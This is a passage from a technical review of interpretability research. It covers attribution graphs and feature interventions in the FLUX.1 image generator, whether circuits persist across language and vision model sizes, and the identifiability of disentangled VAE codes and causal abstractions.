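In the cat result, the graph helps find an inhibiting feature that someone looking for cat features by their activity would miss, because it is active on the word "dog". However, the two conditions also used different strengths, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the inhibiting feature's effect, as the researchers acknowledge.

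The result for the baseball bat is less certain. When a vision-language model relabelled the images, only 37.5% showed the predicted outcome, because the model still labelled many objects as bats that people saw as plain sticks. The order of the two conditions stayed the same.

In one experiment, a graph showed an earlier feature as the main source for a feature that responds to reflections. Suppressing this source often weakened or removed reflections, while suppressing two features that ranked far lower in the graph left all 85 images unchanged. This control matters because random groups of inputs did nearly as well as the real ones in the VAE follow-up.

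#### Choosing features with and without a graph

FLUX.1 often draws a red stop sign even when prompted for a white one. According to the graphs, text features that associate the object with red can outweigh those for the requested colour. Mazur and colleagues tried to correct this by suppressing an image feature for red and three text features, and compared ways of choosing those three. They tested each method on eight prompts, with 30 seeds per prompt.

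| Choice of the three text features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| None, only the image feature for red | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Features that tend to be active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Features from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The features from the graph clearly helped, but a simple search for features active at the same time did almost as well, and the 5.4-point difference in colour accuracy isn't statistically significant. The graph's features destroyed the object less often, and nearly all the damage they did came from one prompt for a blue strawberry, where they destroyed it on every seed. When the vision-language model labelled the images, the difference in destroyed objects shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 points and was no longer significant.

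The advantage was larger on two other pretrained models. When the unmodified model drew the usual colour, the graph's features corrected it in 82% of cases on FLUX.1 [dev], compared with 63% for features active at the same time. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they corrected it in 66% of cases, compared with 41%. A single vision-language model provided all the labels for these two generators. Its labels agreed with people's 88% of the time in the FLUX.1 [schnell] colour experiment, so the results are credible but less secure than they would be with human labels.

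#### Failures and unexplained computation

Some failures show the limits of using tracing for control. For the prompt "a room without a cat", the text features correctly represented emptiness, but amplifying them barely affected the picture. Suppressing the text features for the cat removed it every time. For "a bicycle with square wheels", suppressing roundness features had no effect, and amplifying image features for angular shapes only drew square outlines around wheels that stayed round. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the text stream can represent a request correctly without changing the image stream.

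The graphs also leave much of the computation unexplained. On average, the features in a graph accounted for 84% of the input to a text feature but only 46% for an image feature. For image features, another 30% came from errors, which include the transcoders' mistakes and the contributions of features that the researchers didn't trace further. The model's initial inputs accounted for 12%, and the rest was lost when the researchers discarded weak contributions and simplified the graph.

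The stored errors keep the model's output unchanged while the researchers trace a graph. Without those errors, replacing all 32 MLPs with transcoders at once changes the image. The resulting compressed images had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals, where 1 means exactly the same direction. They kept the broad composition but lost fine detail.

Mazur and colleagues also compared the effects the graphs predicted with the effects of removing features from the original model. On 30 target features, the rank correlation was 0.66 for smaller graphs than they normally use and 0.69 for larger ones. The graphs therefore predict fairly well, though far from perfectly, which features matter most to each other.

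The graphs don't include the other 41 blocks of FLUX.1. These blocks still run during the interventions, so the researchers can see that suppressing a feature changes the final picture, but not how the later blocks contributed.

Fixing the attention weights also leaves their computation out of the graph. In the toy DiTs, L2H8 works by making certain positions attend to the word "above". A graph with fixed attention could show information moving from that word to those positions, but not why the positions attended to it. If FLUX.1 contained the same relation circuit, this method would miss the step that uses the word to select a location.

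## What size did to circuits in language and vision models

Wang and colleagues' toy DiTs ranged about 32-fold in size, and all but the smallest had heads for spatial relations. Language models allow a broader comparison because developers often train one design at many sizes on the same text.

Take the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a good language model completes with "Mary". When the model gets larger, a finding about how it does this could persist in three senses:

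- **The algorithm:** the larger model goes through the same steps, such as detecting the repeated name, ruling it out and copying the other one.
- **The kind of component:** both models have attention heads that do a given job, such as copying a name.
- **The particular component:** the same head keeps the same job. Researchers can check this only within one model as training continues, because head numbers don't correspond between models.

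### One family of models at several sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing size alone in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for circuits in Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The Pythia models all learned from the same text, and each has 154 saved versions from different points in training.

Tigges and colleagues tested the models on four simple tasks: completing the sentence about John and Mary, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, making a verb agree with its subject, and continuing "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each task, they estimated how much each connection between components matters. Then they looked for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance when everything outside it receives activations from an altered prompt, such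 as one in which Mary gives the drink.

In the 160-million-parameter model, the circuit for the John and Mary task has three steps. Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads pass this information to name-mover heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy it. Copy suppression heads also make the repeated name less likely.

The algorithm largely persisted. For each step, Tigges and colleagues removed the relevant heads and compared the damage with that from removing every component that could have contributed. The heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect, and for more than 70% in the final step. These shares stayed stable through training and were high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. Still, a share of 60% leaves 40% to other components, which could work differently in a larger model.

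Most kinds of component persisted too, with some differences. The larger models also use duplicate-token heads to detect the repeated name, but the 160-million-parameter model doesn't. Copy suppression heads made GPT-2 worse at this task in an earlier study, but they make Pythia better at it. A researcher who finds the same kind of head in two models could therefore be wrong to assume that it has the same effect in both.

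Individual components often changed roles during training. One attention head in the 160-million-parameter model started copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which predicts the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that role late in training while another head took over. Performance hardly changed in either case.

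Circuits also tended to have more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for the years task, 0.72 for the names and verb agreement tasks, and 0.6 for the pronoun task. If these correlations come from the six Pythia sizes in this range, only the first is statistically significant. Some growth is expected because the number of attention heads rises from 48 in the smallest model to 1,024 in the largest.

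Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and most of the models ended up about equally good at them. This makes circuits more likely to persist as models grow, since there is little pressure to replace a method that already works. They acknowledge that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms, and that other model families could behave differently.

### Heads that matter less as models grow

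Models get better at in-context learning, a harder task, as they grow. A prompt gives a few examples, such as countries followed by their capitals, and the model has to continue the pattern for a new country.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the discovery of induction heads in two-layer models, where a pair of heads works together to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, they predict "B". The weights of large models were much harder to analyse, so the researchers defined induction heads there by their copying behaviour and then looked for evidence that the mechanism was the same. Finding an induction head in a large model therefore establishes that it behaves like those in the small model, but showing that it uses the same mechanism takes more work.

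A rival explanation involves function vectors, which are compact representations of a task. When researchers extract one from certain attention heads and add it to the model's activations, the model performs the task without useful examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that some of the heads that matter most for this in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, don't behave like induction heads on random repeated text.

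Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two explanations in twelve models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both behaviours, replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their averages, and then measured accuracy on 19 tasks.

Few heads were among the top 2% on both scores, but heads that scored high on one usually scored fairly high on the other. Removing induction heads could therefore also remove some of the function-vector mechanism. To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads, then did the reverse. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads did much more, and the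 gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had similar effects.

Yin and Steinhardt conclude that their results challenge strong versions of universality. Both kinds of component exist at every model size studied, but their relative importance changes with size. Someone who studied only the smallest model would overestimate how much a 7-billion-parameter model depends on induction heads to learn from examples.

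The smallest model makes this comparison coarse, though, because its top 2% is just one of its 48 heads. Its function-vector scores are also very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small for the mechanism to develop. The trend across the other models is better evidence.

The choice of measure mattered even more than model size. Earlier work had measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th word fragment of a text than the 50th. By that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusion differs from earlier ones mainly because they used a different measure. As in the VAE papers, a change of measure can make a finding seem to disappear.

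Some heads also changed roles across the Pythia checkpoints. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. A description of a head that is correct at one checkpoint may therefore be wrong at a later one.

### Adding numbers on a clock

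Arithmetic allows a comparison between tiny models trained on a single task and general language models thousands of times larger. Researchers found that some one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as hours do, place each number on a circle. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. With a period of $T$, it can use the identity

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T} = \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\cos\frac{2\pi b}{T} - \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\sin\frac{2\pi b}{T}.$$

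To add 37 and 45 on a circle with a period of 10, place 37 at seven tenths of a turn and 45 at five tenths. Together they make 1.2 turns, which ends at two tenths, so the last digit is 2. A circle with a period of 100 gives 82, but 182 falls at the same point, so addition also needs information about overall size.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found this combination in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The models represent a number $a$ approximately as a linear function of

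$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots\right],$$

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The straight part and the circles together form a kind of helix. To test whether the models use it, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a prompt with a different first number and inserted the helix's approximation of the original number's activation. They then measured how much this increased the model's preference for the original answer.

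The table gives the largest effect in any layer. The last column compares the helix with an equally compact approximation that makes no assumption about circles.

| Task | Full activation | Helix | Helix's share | Approximation without circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 86% | 6.13 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 95% | 6.16 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 83% | 5.24 |
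| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 66% | 6.65 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 68% | 4.77 |

The helix works well for addition and subtraction but does worse than the approximation without circles on the other three tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the models may also represent numbers in other ways for those tasks.

The evidence for the algorithm is most detailed in GPT-J. A few attention heads bring the two numbers together at the end of the prompt, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Patching 17 of the 448 attention heads has 80% of the effect of patching all of them. For the other two models, Kantamneni and Tegmark infer the same algorithm mainly from finding a helix for the sum, which is weaker evidence because a helix for 82 doesn't show how the network calculated 82. Other researchers had argued that the same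 three models add using rules of thumb in individual neurons, and had found a different circular algorithm in some small transformers.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, also found periodic number features. They concluded that attention layers mainly do the modular arithmetic, such as determining whether the answer is even, while MLPs mainly estimate the answer's size. In GPT-J, MLPs seem to do most of both, so the kind of component that uses these features may differ between models.

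Training data can matter more than size here. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained only on addition used just the slowly varying features and were less accurate. Giving such a model the number embeddings (the vectors that represent numbers at the input) from a pretrained model restored its performance. A model trained on a narrow task can evidently lack part of the mechanism that a general model uses for it.

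#### Similar features that work differently

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, tested how much these similarities mean. They measured how strongly number embeddings repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Peaks at these periods appeared in every system they examined, including older word embeddings and networks that aren't transformers. The peaks even appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

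These peaks don't guarantee a usable code. Fu and colleagues illustrate this by splitting a number into its last digit $r$ and the rest $m$, so that 47 has $r = 7$ and $m = 4$, and embedding it as

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm.$$

The strength of the repetition with period 10 depends only on $A$. All numbers ending in 7 are close together when $B$ is small, but when $B$ is large they are scattered among numbers with other endings, and a linear classifier can no longer pick them out.

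The same thing happened in trained models. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time), each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The LSTM's number embeddings had the stronger repeating pattern with period 10, but a linear classifier could identify a number's last digit only from the transformer's embeddings. It scored 85 on the transformer and about 0 on the LSTM, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Adding residual connections to the LSTM raised the score above chance.

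The transformer's performance also depended on which numbers occurred with which words and with each other in the training text. When Fu and colleagues replaced each number in that text with a random one, drawn with the original frequencies, the peaks remained but performance fell to chance.

With suitable data and training, the usable code persisted across a 5,400-fold range of model sizes, the widest in any of these studies. In pretrained models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, linear classifiers could identify a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly. However, like a DCI score, this accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the code or has a particular circuit for it.

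### Partial explanations of larger models

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) looked for a simple algorithm in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The model had to output "yes" if a price was within a given range and "no" otherwise. One hypothesis was that it computes two yes-or-no values, one for whether the price is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit.

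To test this, their method learns a rotation of the model's activations in which some coordinates act as one of these values. Suppose the range is $1.30 to $8.55 and the price is $9.50. The model says "no" because the price is too high. The researchers then replace the coordinates for the upper limit with those from a prompt in which the price was low enough. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now say "yes".

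The model did what the two-value algorithm predicted in up to 86% of such swaps, about the same as its 85% accuracy on the task. An algorithm that makes a separate check only for the lower limit reached 90%. A hypothesis based on the midpoint of the range reached 70%, and one that treats the range as a single unit reached 72%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation.

The coordinates also worked in situations that weren't used to find them. They scored 95% on a new price range, and 83% both when irrelevant text came first and when the model had to answer "True" or "False". These checks were essential because the method also found coordinates that scored up to 69% in a model with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. Those coordinates scored 0% in the new situations. Wu and colleagues suggest that very large models may be more prone to such accidental matches.

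A method developed on small, specially trained models worked on a general model thousands of units wide. The experiments used only one model size, however, so they don't show that an algorithm persisted as a model grew. Each yes-or-no value took up 5–10% of the activation space, or roughly 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions. A single variable in a large model may therefore need far more room than one latent dimension of a small VAE.

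#### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, chooses the letter A, B, C or D once it has determined which answer is correct. The table gives accuracy on a standard set of multiple-choice questions, scored either by the letter or by the text of the answer.

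| Model size | By letter | By text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so only the largest model could choose the correct letter. Studying the smaller models would not have revealed this circuit, because they couldn't do the task. Lieberum and colleagues suspect the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because the task is inherently hard.

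The methods worked at this size. The model has 5,120 attention heads, but 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. Patching all 45 components together recovered most of the model's performance on the six subjects studied. These components are close to the output, so patching them also carries over what earlier layers computed. The result therefore locates the last part of the circuit but leaves most of the reasoning unexplained.

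The researchers had less success explaining what the most important heads compute. These "correct letter" heads attend to the label of the correct answer and copy it. They seemed to select "the $N$th item in a list", and three dimensions were enough to describe how they match an answer to its label. A complete description would also work when the labels are random letters such as O, E, B and P, but in that test the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the heads use a somewhat general feature for list position together with something specific to A, B, C and D.

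They also tried numbers as labels, but the model itself did badly on those questions, so the failure there says little about the explanation.

Chinchilla dates from 2022, and none of these studies traced a circuit in a frontier language model of 2026. Each percentage applies to a narrow task that the researchers chose partly because the model does it well, so the percentages don't add up to a share of everything a model does.

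### Units and circuits in vision models

Image classifiers are closer to the VAE studies than language models are, because their inputs are images. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) examines whether individual units in these classifiers become easier to understand as models and datasets grow. There was some reason to expect this, since a larger network has more units and might not need to use the same one for several unrelated features.

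The study covered 767 units from nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that don't, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. If they could pick the right one, they presumably understood something about what the unit responds to.

Participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine models, against 50% for guessing. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and participants did slightly worse on the newest models than on GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. Training on 400 million images instead of 1 million made no clear difference overall, although it may have made later layers easier to understand and earlier ones harder.

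Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the test images were the most extreme examples in the dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy fell sharply.

The study doesn't isolate size as well as the Pythia comparison does, because its larger models also have different designs, and its models trained on more images learned from captions instead of fixed categories. Its largest model is also hundreds of times smaller than FLUX.2. The results are still good evidence that making a vision model larger doesn't automatically make its units clearer, but they don't rule out clearer features spread across many units.

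#### Replacing units with features

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for such features with SAEs. They adapted circuit tracing from language models. This method follows connections between sparse features, much as Mazur and colleagues did in FLUX.1.

Circuits are harder to trace in images because a vision transformer processes hundreds of patches, whereas studies of language models often use short prompts. Kim and colleagues simplified the problem by taking features from the running total between layers, without modelling the attention heads, and by averaging each feature over all patches. They then worked backwards from the predicted category, keeping the features in each layer that most strongly influenced those already selected.

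The tests covered three vision transformers: one trained on labelled images, DINOv2 (trained on unlabelled images) and CLIP (trained on captioned images). The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes, using 1,500 images.

| Measure | Labelled images | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance kept by the feature circuit | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Performance kept by a circuit of neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
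| Performance kept by random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Performance lost when removing the feature circuit | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Performance lost when removing random features | 78.1% | 90.1% | 84.4% |

Feature circuits clearly did better than neurons or random features at preserving the classification. The losses in the last two rows are less informative because removing random features also destroyed most of the performance. The search method also made a large difference. Without a correction for noisy gradients, the circuit for CLIP kept only 52.2%, so a poor score could result from the search method rather than from the model lacking a compact circuit.

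The three models were trained differently, so comparing them doesn't test the effect of size, but it does give better evidence about kinds of component. Kim and colleagues found features that respond to curves at particular angles, much like the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues described in convolutional classifiers. They also found features for particular rows, columns and patches, which together cover the whole image. A vision transformer can therefore have features dedicated to position, though Mazur and colleagues found no clear ones among the image features of FLUX.1.

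### From next words to denoised images

The language results suggest only that a large image generator may well use the same algorithm as a small one, with similar kinds of component, if both can do the task and they share a design and training data. Moving from a small VAE to FLUX.2 changes the design and the data and increases the size roughly 64,000-fold, whereas the comparison of algorithms in Pythia covered less than a 20-fold increase.

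The LSTM had the same training data as the transformer and was about the same size, but it encoded numbers differently, partly because it lacked residual connections. The small VAEs also lack residual connections, while DiTs have them. VAEs and DiTs may still represent position in the same way, but a similar pattern in their activations would be only weak evidence of that.

The kind of output also affects what researchers can measure. In the John and Mary task, the network runs once and the researcher compares its scores for two words. An image generator has no single correct picture, and its output contains many thousands of values. Researchers have to choose a measure of performance, such as the position of an object, a classifier's output or the error in removing noise, before they can say that a circuit keeps 80% of it. That choice can change which components they identify, as the work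 on in-context learning showed.

With a continuous output, a researcher can measure how many pixels an object moved instead of only whether a word changed, and can therefore detect a component with a small effect. The denoising error also provides a precise measure at each step. But the average error can be low even when a small object is in the wrong place, because the object takes up little of the image.

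A circuit that reproduces most of the network's output at one denoising step still needs a separate test over the whole process. Its errors become part of the next step's input, where they may grow or the network may correct them. The relevant components can also change between steps, as they did in FLUX.1, where the influence of text fell sharply. The language studies mostly avoid these problems by examining a single predicted word.

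Averaging features over patches, as Kim and colleagues did, would also be risky in a generator. The generator may represent an object's position only by which patches the features are active in, and averaging removes that information.

The comparison would be much cleaner if developers trained DiTs of several sizes on the same captioned photographs and saved checkpoints, as in Pythia. Researchers could then trace a task that even the smallest model can do, such as placing one object on the left, and check whether the larger models use the same steps, the same kinds of component, or both.

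## Whether a recovered causal graph belongs to the model

A causal graph can carry over from one model to another only if it describes the model rather than the choices of the person who drew it. The graph for dSprites, with its arrows between factors and latent dimensions, could be read as either of two claims. The first is that the latent dimensions match the causes that generated the data, with one dimension corresponding to horizontal position, for example. The second is that the network's computation matches a simpler causal model, in which some internal quantity represents position and the rest of the network uses it as position. Different fields study these claims, and the second can be true of a network even if the first is false.

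### Rotating a latent code

Suppose a VAE has two latent dimensions. The first, $z_1$, encodes a heart's horizontal position and the second, $z_2$, encodes its size. Both follow independent standard normal distributions, as in the prior. Now define a new code by turning the old one through 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The density of the old code depends only on the distance from the origin:

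$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$$

Since $u_1^2 + u_2^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$, the new numbers are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that reverses the rotation and then applies the old decoder will produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. It needs no extra layers, because a small VAE's decoder starts with a linear layer whose weights can absorb the reverse rotation.

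The causal graph is different, though. Raising $u_1$ by one unit moves the heart by 0.71 units and enlarges it by 0.71 units, so each dimension now has arrows to both factors. If position and size are the only factors, the DCI score falls from 1 to 0. Unlabelled images cannot determine which of the two codes is the true one, however many are collected, because both VAEs generate the same images.

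Locatello and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any prior with at least two dimensions, all independent, there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations $f$ that leave the distribution of codes unchanged but make every new dimension depend on every old one:

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ almost everywhere}$$

The prior doesn't have to be a bell curve. With a uniform prior, for example, one can convert each dimension to a bell curve, rotate the code and convert it back. Unsupervised learning therefore can't identify the disentangled code without assumptions about both the model and the data.

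The theorem doesn't rule out disentanglement in practice, since real models and datasets may have structure that favours one code. It also doesn't cast doubt on measurements of a single trained VAE, such as whether changing its third dimension moves the heart. But another VAE trained on the same images might not give position its own dimension.

An ordinary VAE makes one assumption that can favour the original code over the rotated one. Its encoder gives each dimension its own uncertainty but can't represent correlations between them. Suppose the code records position with an uncertainty of 0.1 and size with an uncertainty of 0.5. In the rotated code, the same uncertainty forms a tilted ellipse, which the encoder can only approximate with a circle, with an uncertainty of 0.14 in each dimension. If the decoder is roughly linear, this approximation raises the loss by about 0.96 at β = 1, so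 training would favour the original code.

If both uncertainties are equal, the ellipse is a circle and rotating it does not increase the loss. Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites may be close to this, because moving a shape sideways changes about as many pixels as moving it up or down. Training might then be as likely to produce dimensions for the two diagonals as for left–right and up–down.

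### Seeds, penalties and model selection

To find out how much such built-in assumptions help, Locatello and colleagues trained six types of VAE at six penalty strengths on seven datasets, four of which were versions of dSprites. They used 50 random seeds for each combination.

On average, the type of VAE explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Type and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good penalty strength. Roy and colleagues used only three seeds per combination, so three different seeds could easily have changed some of their rankings.

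Someone training VAEs on unlabelled photographs would also need a way to recognise the good runs. Reconstruction error, the KL term, the full training objective and an estimate of total correlation did not identify them reliably. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the type of VAE and penalty strength on one dataset, then using those settings on another. The table shows how often they did at least as well as a randomly selected model.

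| Where the settings came from | Did at least as well as a random model |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, same disentanglement score | 80.7% |
| Same dataset, different score | 62.6% |
| Different dataset, same score | 59.3% |
| Different dataset, different score | 54.9% |

Gondal and colleagues had more success with transferred settings, but their datasets all showed the same scene. Even when the settings are good, a researcher can't use them to predict which seeds will turn out well.

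In the same study, stronger penalties made the dimensions of the sampled codes less dependent on one another, as intended, but the encoder's means generally became more dependent. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises correlations between the means. Researchers usually treat the means as the code, so their causal graphs may connect quantities that the penalty did not make independent.

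### Information that restores uniqueness

Causal representation learning studies when a model can recover the variables that generated its data. In the usual setup, unknown variables $c$ produce an observation $x = g(c)$ and may also affect one another. The goal is to recover $c$ up to the order and scale of its entries, and often the causal arrows between them.

Joshi and colleagues describe three kinds of information that make this possible: interventions on the variables, natural variation such as change over time, and assumptions such as independence or sparsity. Most results combine more than one. They cite *Weakly Supervised Causal Representation Learning* by Brehmer and colleagues (2022) as an example of combining interventions with assumptions about the causal mechanisms.

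The rotated VAE shows how paired data can help. Take two hearts of the same size at positions −1 and 1. In the original code, only one number changes between them, as $(z_1, z_2)$ goes from $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$. In the rotated code, both numbers change, as $(u_1, u_2)$ goes from $(-0.71, 0.71)$ to $(0.71, -0.71)$. A method that favours codes in which few dimensions change within a pair would reject the rotated code. In general, the method needs pairs for every factor, and the order and scale of the dimensions remain arbitrary.

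Natural images rarely come in such pairs. Successive video frames are the closest substitute, but they can't separate factors that always change together, as position and size often do in Klindt and colleagues' videos. Captions also describe some factors, but two captioned photographs usually differ in far more than their captions mention.

A trained generator can produce pairs of images on demand, such as Surkov and colleagues' pig and bunny. These pairs are useful for studying the generator, although changing one word of the prompt can alter several properties of the image.

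Similarly, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with different dictionaries of features can reconstruct a layer's activations about equally well, so a good reconstruction doesn't make the features unique. Joshi and colleagues describe an SAE that learns from paired texts. If the pairs vary the concepts in enough different ways, the features for those concepts are unique up to order and scale. They add that a unique feature may still play no part in the model's computation, and that only an intervention can establish whether it does.

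### A test with real light

Researchers mostly test causal representation learning on synthetic data that satisfy each method's assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested it on a physical system with known causes in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*. Their "light tunnel" has a coloured light source at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarising filters in between. The five causes are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters.

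The images are much simpler than ordinary photographs. Pixel values rise almost linearly with the brightness of the lights until the camera overexposes, and the filters transmit a fraction of the light roughly proportional to $\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$ plus a small constant. A network trained with labels could predict all five causes from new images, so the images contain the necessary information.

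One of the methods Gamella and colleagues tested, contrastive causal representation learning, requires images from separate interventions on each cause. They supplied these, with 60,000 images in total, and made the causes follow a graph they chose. They also ran the method on images from a simulator with no noise. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Images | Correlation between recovered and true causes | Errors in the recovered graph |
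|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.891 | 2.0 |
| Real | 0.285 | 7.6 |

The five runs also produced very different graphs on the real images. The light source flickers and the camera adds noise, but the method assumes that the same causes always produce exactly the same image. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to such noise.

A second method, which combined camera images with sensor readings, failed to separate the two filter angles, even though one sensor recorded one of them almost perfectly. None of the three methods tested consistently recovered the causes, and most failed on the simulated data too.

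This negative result is serious because the methods had the extra information their theory requires and the images were simple. Success would have been weaker evidence, as Gamella and colleagues acknowledge, because a method that works in a light tunnel could still fail elsewhere. They also chose the causal relationships, so the test covers how causes turn into images, but not whether causes in the world are related as the methods assume.

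### When a network matches a simpler model

Someone studying a trained network can ask what it computes without asking what generated the data, so camera noise is no obstacle. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and change a network's activations with perfect precision, which they can't do with the variables in weather, brains or economies. In a sense, researchers already know every causal fact about the network, but they lack a simpler description that stays faithful to those facts.

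A causal model, in this framework, is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. A neural network is a causal model with a very large number of variables. A simpler causal model $A$ is an abstraction of the network $N$ if interventions have matching effects in both:

$$\tau(N_i) = A_{\omega(i)}$$

Here $N_i$ is the state of the network after intervention $i$, $\tau$ translates network states into states of the simpler model, and $\omega$ translates the interventions. Intervening in the network and then translating its state with $\tau$ must give the same result as translating the intervention with $\omega$ and applying it to the simpler model.

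A network could take two pairs of shapes and answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A simpler model of this network might compute whether the left pair matches ($L$) and whether the right pair matches ($R$), then compare $L$ and $R$.

| Input | Left pair | Right pair | $L$ | $R$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | heart, heart | square, ellipse | yes | no | no |
| Second | heart, square | ellipse, ellipse | no | yes | no |
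| First, with $L$ from the second | – | – | no | no | yes |

An interchange intervention runs the network on the first input but replaces the activations that supposedly hold $L$ with those from the second. If the simpler model is right, the network should output "yes", although it outputs "no" for each input alone. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. Wu and colleagues used this kind of test on Alpaca.

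To test whether a VAE's third latent dimension encodes only horizontal position, a researcher could take its value from the code of a large heart on the right and insert it into the code of a small heart on the left. If the hypothesis is right, the decoder should produce a small heart on the right. The swap is ordinary activation patching, but the test is stricter because the output has to change in the predicted way. CES measures only how much the picture changes.

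The rotated VAE fails this test. Copying $u_1$ from the heart at position 1 to the heart of the same size at −1 produces a heart in the centre that is one unit larger. But if the researcher undoes the rotation, swaps the position and then rotates the code again, the heart moves correctly. Both VAEs therefore match the same simple causal model, even though only one has a disentangled code. A finding about a direction in the code is more likely to carry over between such models than a finding about a numbered dimension.

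Researchers can find the rotation with distributed alignment search, which trains it until swaps produce the answers that the simpler model predicts. This raises the question of how much freedom the search should have.

### Maps that fit any network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the search can use any invertible map, including non-linear ones, almost any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it. The proof rests on fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that some setting of each layer could produce each possible output.

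If activations differ for every input, they identify the input, so a sufficiently powerful map can compute any variable in the algorithm from them and place it in its own coordinate. After a swap, the reverse map can produce activations that lead to the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues trained a small network on a version of the matching-pairs task. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stopped keeping the two comparisons separate. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Non-linear maps reached more than 80% even on networks with random weights.

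They also tested Pythia language models on the task of completing a sentence about two people, such as John and Mary. The proposed algorithm works out the order in which the names are repeated, then chooses a name. A non-linear map gave perfect accuracy on models with random weights, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. It also worked, somewhat less well, on the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. A flexible map can therefore score highly even on a network that doesn't run the algorithm.

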